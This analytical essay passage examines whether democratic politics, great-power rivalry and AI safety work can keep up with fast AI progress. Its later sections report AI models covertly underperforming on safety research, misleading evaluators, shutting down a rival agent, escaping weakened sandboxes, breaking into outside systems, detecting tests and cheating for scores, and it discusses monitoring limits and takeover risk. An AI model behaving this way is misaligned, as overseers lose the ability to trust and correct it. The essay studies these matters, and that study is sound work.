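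Germany was poor by today's standards. Przeworski and Limongi guess that its income was about $1,474 per person in 1933, and that Italy's was $1,814 in 1922, when Mussolini took power. They admit that these figures come from a "rather heroic" extrapolation from 1950, but both are so far below $6,055 that even large errors would hardly matter. In the postwar sample, democracies with incomes between $1,001 and $2,000 had about a 6 percent chance of falling in any year, so German democracy would have been fragile even without a depression.

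The Depression also cut both jobs and output, which left less to share. In an AI boom, unemployment would rise while output soared, so the government could afford to support everyone if it chose to. The comparison is too gloomy in that respect, but it may be too hopeful about jobs, because many of those lost in the 1930s eventually came back and those lost to AI might not.

Southern Europe in the early 2010s is a closer match in income. As unemployment rose in Greece, Portugal and Spain, people lost trust in their political institutions, but all three countries remained democracies. These cases are evidence about how voters react to losing work, but not about what happens when a government no longer needs its voters to work, because all of these governments still needed them to.

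### Whether democracies are responding

Workers have already forced some limits on automation. Hollywood screenwriters won restrictions on AI in scripts in 2023, and American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the complete ban they wanted. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so this pressure is strongest early on. Legislators could also slow a boom considerably if enough of them agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, who has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks.

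Governments have done less about catastrophic risk. In the United States, the main results by late 2026 were an accord with no legal force, a hotline to China, and a bill to ban superintelligence that had not become law. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a *New York Times* headline from September 2026 that described Washington as stirring but mostly slumbering. They report that the Trump administration argues against regulation because the country could fall behind competitors. In early 2025, its cost-cutting drive led to the dismissal of most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

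*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the most pessimistic view of such efforts. It calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain AI companies, because democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates. This goes too far, since public pensions and unemployment benefits do reduce inequality, and voters defend them. But people defend pensions and jobs because they can see what they would lose. Few voters can judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous, so a government that ignores the danger may lose no votes over it until something goes badly wrong.

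### Whether uneven growth would lead to war

Every government in the table also needs to avoid a major war. During a war, no country would let enemy inspectors into its data centres or hold back its own AI, so Aguirre's limits and Amodei's waiting periods would probably be among the first rules countries dropped.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to make war less likely. Countries would have less to fight over if growth made scarce things plentiful. AI could monitor arms-control agreements and might be less prone than leaders to misjudge a rival. It might also allow governments to make promises they couldn't later break.

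But a country can become richer and less secure at the same time if its rival grows faster. Suppose two economies start at the same size and one grows by 2 percent a year. The other will be twice as large in about 36 years if it grows by 4 percent a year, and in about nine years if it grows by 10 percent. Writers since the ancient Greek historian Thucydides have seen such shifts as a cause of war, because the country that is falling behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

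AI also makes military strength harder to judge. Inspectors can't count the abilities of software the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might fear that its rival's AI could find its hidden submarines or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Even if mistaken, that fear could make the government quick to fire in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon thinks the fear probably would be mistaken, because countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence was behind them.

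Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would start a war just to stop the other's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack on data centres might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. This could change if one side's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to the existing danger of a war over the island.

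A visible boom could therefore alarm rival governments as well as warn the public. The danger would be much smaller if the great powers grew at similar rates. Chinese models seem to trail American ones by only about seven months, which is reassuring because a small gap in technology is less likely to become a large gap in power.

It is also doubtful that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States are almost entirely responsible for creating and spreading the claim that China is in such a race. If American leaders keep repeating this claim, the Chinese government may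 decide that it has to start racing.

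## Does safety keep pace as capability rises?

Competent government and peace between the great powers would give people time to prepare for stronger AI, and a boom would give them money, but time and money help only if people can use them to improve safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that they can in their curve, in which societies become safer after they become rich. Many developers also expect that improved versions of the methods they use to control today's models will work on stronger ones.

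Steady improvement in alignment may not be enough to keep risk from rising as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has harmful aims its developers have missed, and a 1 percent chance that a model with such aims could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model's greater capability raises the second figure to 50 percent, the overall risk becomes 5 percent, even though alignment is no worse. To get back to 0.1 percent, developers would have to reduce the chance of missed harmful aims to 0.2 percent, a fiftyfold improvement.

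### How much money goes to safety

Jones finds that in most scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year (about $290 billion in the United States) on reducing AI risk would be justified, even ignoring future generations. The apparent error in Jones's cost calculation matters less at this level. Ten years of this spending would cost about $8,500 per American. At $10 million per life, this spending would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points.

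Actual spending on safety is hard to count because work that makes a model safer often makes it a better product too, but the total is almost certainly far below Jones's figure. Private investment in AI could exceed $2 trillion worldwide in 2026, and companies would have to devote about a seventh of it to safety to match that figure, which covers only the United States.

Anthropic recently moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If each of those people costs $2 million a year, including the computing power they use, the move is worth about $200 million. It would take well over a thousand such moves to reach $290 billion. One of critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, reproduced in thezvi's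 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Some of that computing power will presumably go to safety research, but most will be used to train and run models.

But safety work may lack researchers and clear tasks for them more than it lacks money. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion from investors, so it could have hired many more safety researchers if it had known where to find them and what to ask them to do. An AI developer can also increase safety by delaying a model, a sacrifice like the one Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner makes.

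### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to test its containment during the pause, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. This is good evidence that extra time can improve containment, because engineers can use it to find weaknesses, fix them and check that the fixes hold.

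New problems can also follow quickly, as they did that same year. OpenAI had already halted development in July, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In August it moved resources towards safety and paused some training, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The September incident came about a month later, and OpenAI expects to pause again. The earlier repairs may have been incomplete, or more capable models may have found weaknesses that older ones could not.

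In late September, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in an agent that has to work for days, but it also makes the agent more likely to push past a limit, a problem OpenAI noticed here before release.

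Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

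The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can develop better methods with the models they have, then use them when the run begins. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout the automation of research. Lifland expects it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

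A company that wants to improve its security before it creates something worth stealing can use the full six weeks. But by these estimates, researchers trying to solve alignment before dangerous systems exist anywhere gain only two or three days.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. It accepts that there probably was some delay, since Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

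### Why companies don't wait longer

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identifies the basic difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

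Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and competitors then take more interest in the practice. Published safety methods can spread the same way. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and considers those practices inadequate.

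Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day the company announced the delay. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

As AI progress speeds up, safety researchers have less time for each step in capability. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, a step that used to take a year now takes six months, and safety research that continued at its old speed gets half as much done in that time. AI can speed up safety research too, so whether safety keeps pace depends on how much AI helps with safety research compared with capabilities research.

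### Evidence that safety methods still work

The most encouraging results come from tests of whether models stay within a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Anthropic weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (November 2026).

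A more capable model was therefore much better behaved on this test than one released five months earlier. Bad behaviour need not increase with capability, and developers can greatly reduce a fault once they know about it. But nearly all the improvement came before Opus 5.5, and the difference between the last two models is too small to mean much. A 3 percent rate would also be alarming in ordinary use, where a company might give a model a million tasks. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since the tests are set up to make bad behaviour tempting.

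Anthropic makes a similar point about an incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a test. The company said that many of the behaviours involved had "changed considerably" across model generations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Even thezvi, who doubts that careful operations will be enough for superintelligence, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

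Still, a lower failure rate doesn't always mean less danger. In April 2026, thezvi's *Claude Mythos* discussed Anthropic's view that its most aligned model so far could also have the most dangerous failures. People give a better model harder tasks and supervise it less. If failures become twelve times rarer but each one does twelve times as much damage, the expected harm stays the same. Failures in the sandbox test became roughly twelve times rarer from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2.

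### Evidence that oversight is getting harder

A model's behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if it would behave the same way elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. It also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Rodriguez reports that testers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found it could tell about half the time that it was in a test. OpenAI released the model even though, according to Rodriguez, the testers had told the company they could not judge whether it was safe.

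A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily hiding anything. If it is just as suspicious during real work, its suspicion gives it no reason to behave differently in tests. The concern is a model that can tell tests from real work and behaves better in tests. The sandbox results could reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

Developers therefore also rely on monitoring, which includes reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as capability rises. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing its first proposed capability limit to focus on how well people can still monitor a model. This is a sensible priority, but the growing difficulty of monitoring means that one of the main safety methods is weakening as models improve.

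OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when it presented the work as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

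This finding matters because companies hope that AI will help safety research keep up with capabilities. If stronger models work less well on safety than on capabilities, automating research will widen the gap between the two. The cause may be less sinister than it sounds, since the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. But even a model with good intentions can be a bad safety researcher if it doesn't tell anyone when it is holding back. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed the problem, because it hadn't appeared yet.

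Safety scores can also improve while the underlying fault remains. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano thinks no available fix is reliable yet. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one-half if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and considers the risk exceptionally high even with a realistic government response.

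Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training models to do what people want, so his doubts about such methods deserve some weight. But his estimate of 50 percent is a judgement that doesn't follow from the evidence of cheating alone. Cheating on a test and trying to overthrow a government require very different abilities, and perhaps different aims.

Anthropic has warned that AI safety scores can be misleading, and this applies to good and bad scores alike. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Small choices can change the score, such as whether a question is multiple-choice or how the answers are arranged.

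### Why the risk is low now

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* links the change to controlled experiments in which Mythos 5 sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the company reached its rating. It judged unknown misalignment that was both severe and pervasive to be "very unlikely" in these models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. It judged that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed anyway. One limitation the company lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide, and the argument would have to rely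 more on the weaker claim about safeguards.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, so evaluators with more access might reach a different conclusion.

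If they are right, the current record is weak evidence that safety is keeping pace, because a company could correctly report low risk for several generations of models and still be unprepared for the next.

METR reached a similar conclusion about AI that automates AI research in a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covers, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. If outside reviews take that long, reviewers will often finish checking one generation of models around the time the next is released.

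Outside evaluators can't always show the public their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of the reasoning.

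### How far the evidence reaches

Results from current models are most useful for similar systems. Developers have found serious faults in AI agents, often only after an incident, and have substantially reduced some of them within months. They could do this because they can switch the agents off, examine what happened and retrain them. If progress were slow and agents stayed near their current level of capability, repeated correction would probably work fairly well.

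The same evidence is a weaker guide to human-level AI, because companies would run far more copies and people would read a much smaller share of their work. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes that aligned AI systems monitor the others and stay ahead of any misaligned ones. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak thinks this plan would fail on the current path and would require a limit on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set. The plan also depends on AI doing safety work honestly and well, and Astra fell short on this.

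Present results are even weaker evidence about superintelligence. Nobody has seen whether an AI would keep behaving well once it could win a conflict with humanity. Today's failures don't show that a superintelligence would be hostile, either. Some happen because the system misunderstands what people want, and a more intelligent system might make fewer of these mistakes. Others happen because the system pursues a score by any available means, and greater intelligence would make these worse. The most useful thing a developer could learn from the next few generations of models is probably which kind of failure becomes more important as models improve.

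### Predicting the next model

OpenAI wants developers to write a "safety case" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers can predict much of how a new design will fly before its first flight, and AI developers would need to show that they can make similar predictions about their models.

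AI companies could start by publishing predictions before they train a stronger model. A company might predict how often the model will exceed its permissions and how many of its failures a monitor will catch. Outside evaluators would write the tests afterwards, so that the company could not train the model to pass them. They would also check whether the predictions hold in real work, since a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

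Testing for hidden faults would need a separate exercise. One team could give a model a harmful aim, and a second team could try to find it without being told what it is. If the second team found nine out of ten such faults in one generation of models and nine out of ten in a much stronger generation, its method would have kept pace with capability. Methods that examine a model's internal workings would be especially valuable, because they might not depend on how the model behaves.

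A short run of successes would not be enough to show that a safety method will keep working. A method with a one-in-five chance of failing at each new generation would work through three generations about half the time, and through ten about one time in ten. Developers may reach superintelligence in fewer than ten generations.

Failures would be easier to interpret. If a method found nine out of ten planted faults in one model but only five in the next, developers would know, before they trained a stronger model, that safety had fallen behind. They could then stop training until they understood why, provided their competitors stopped too.
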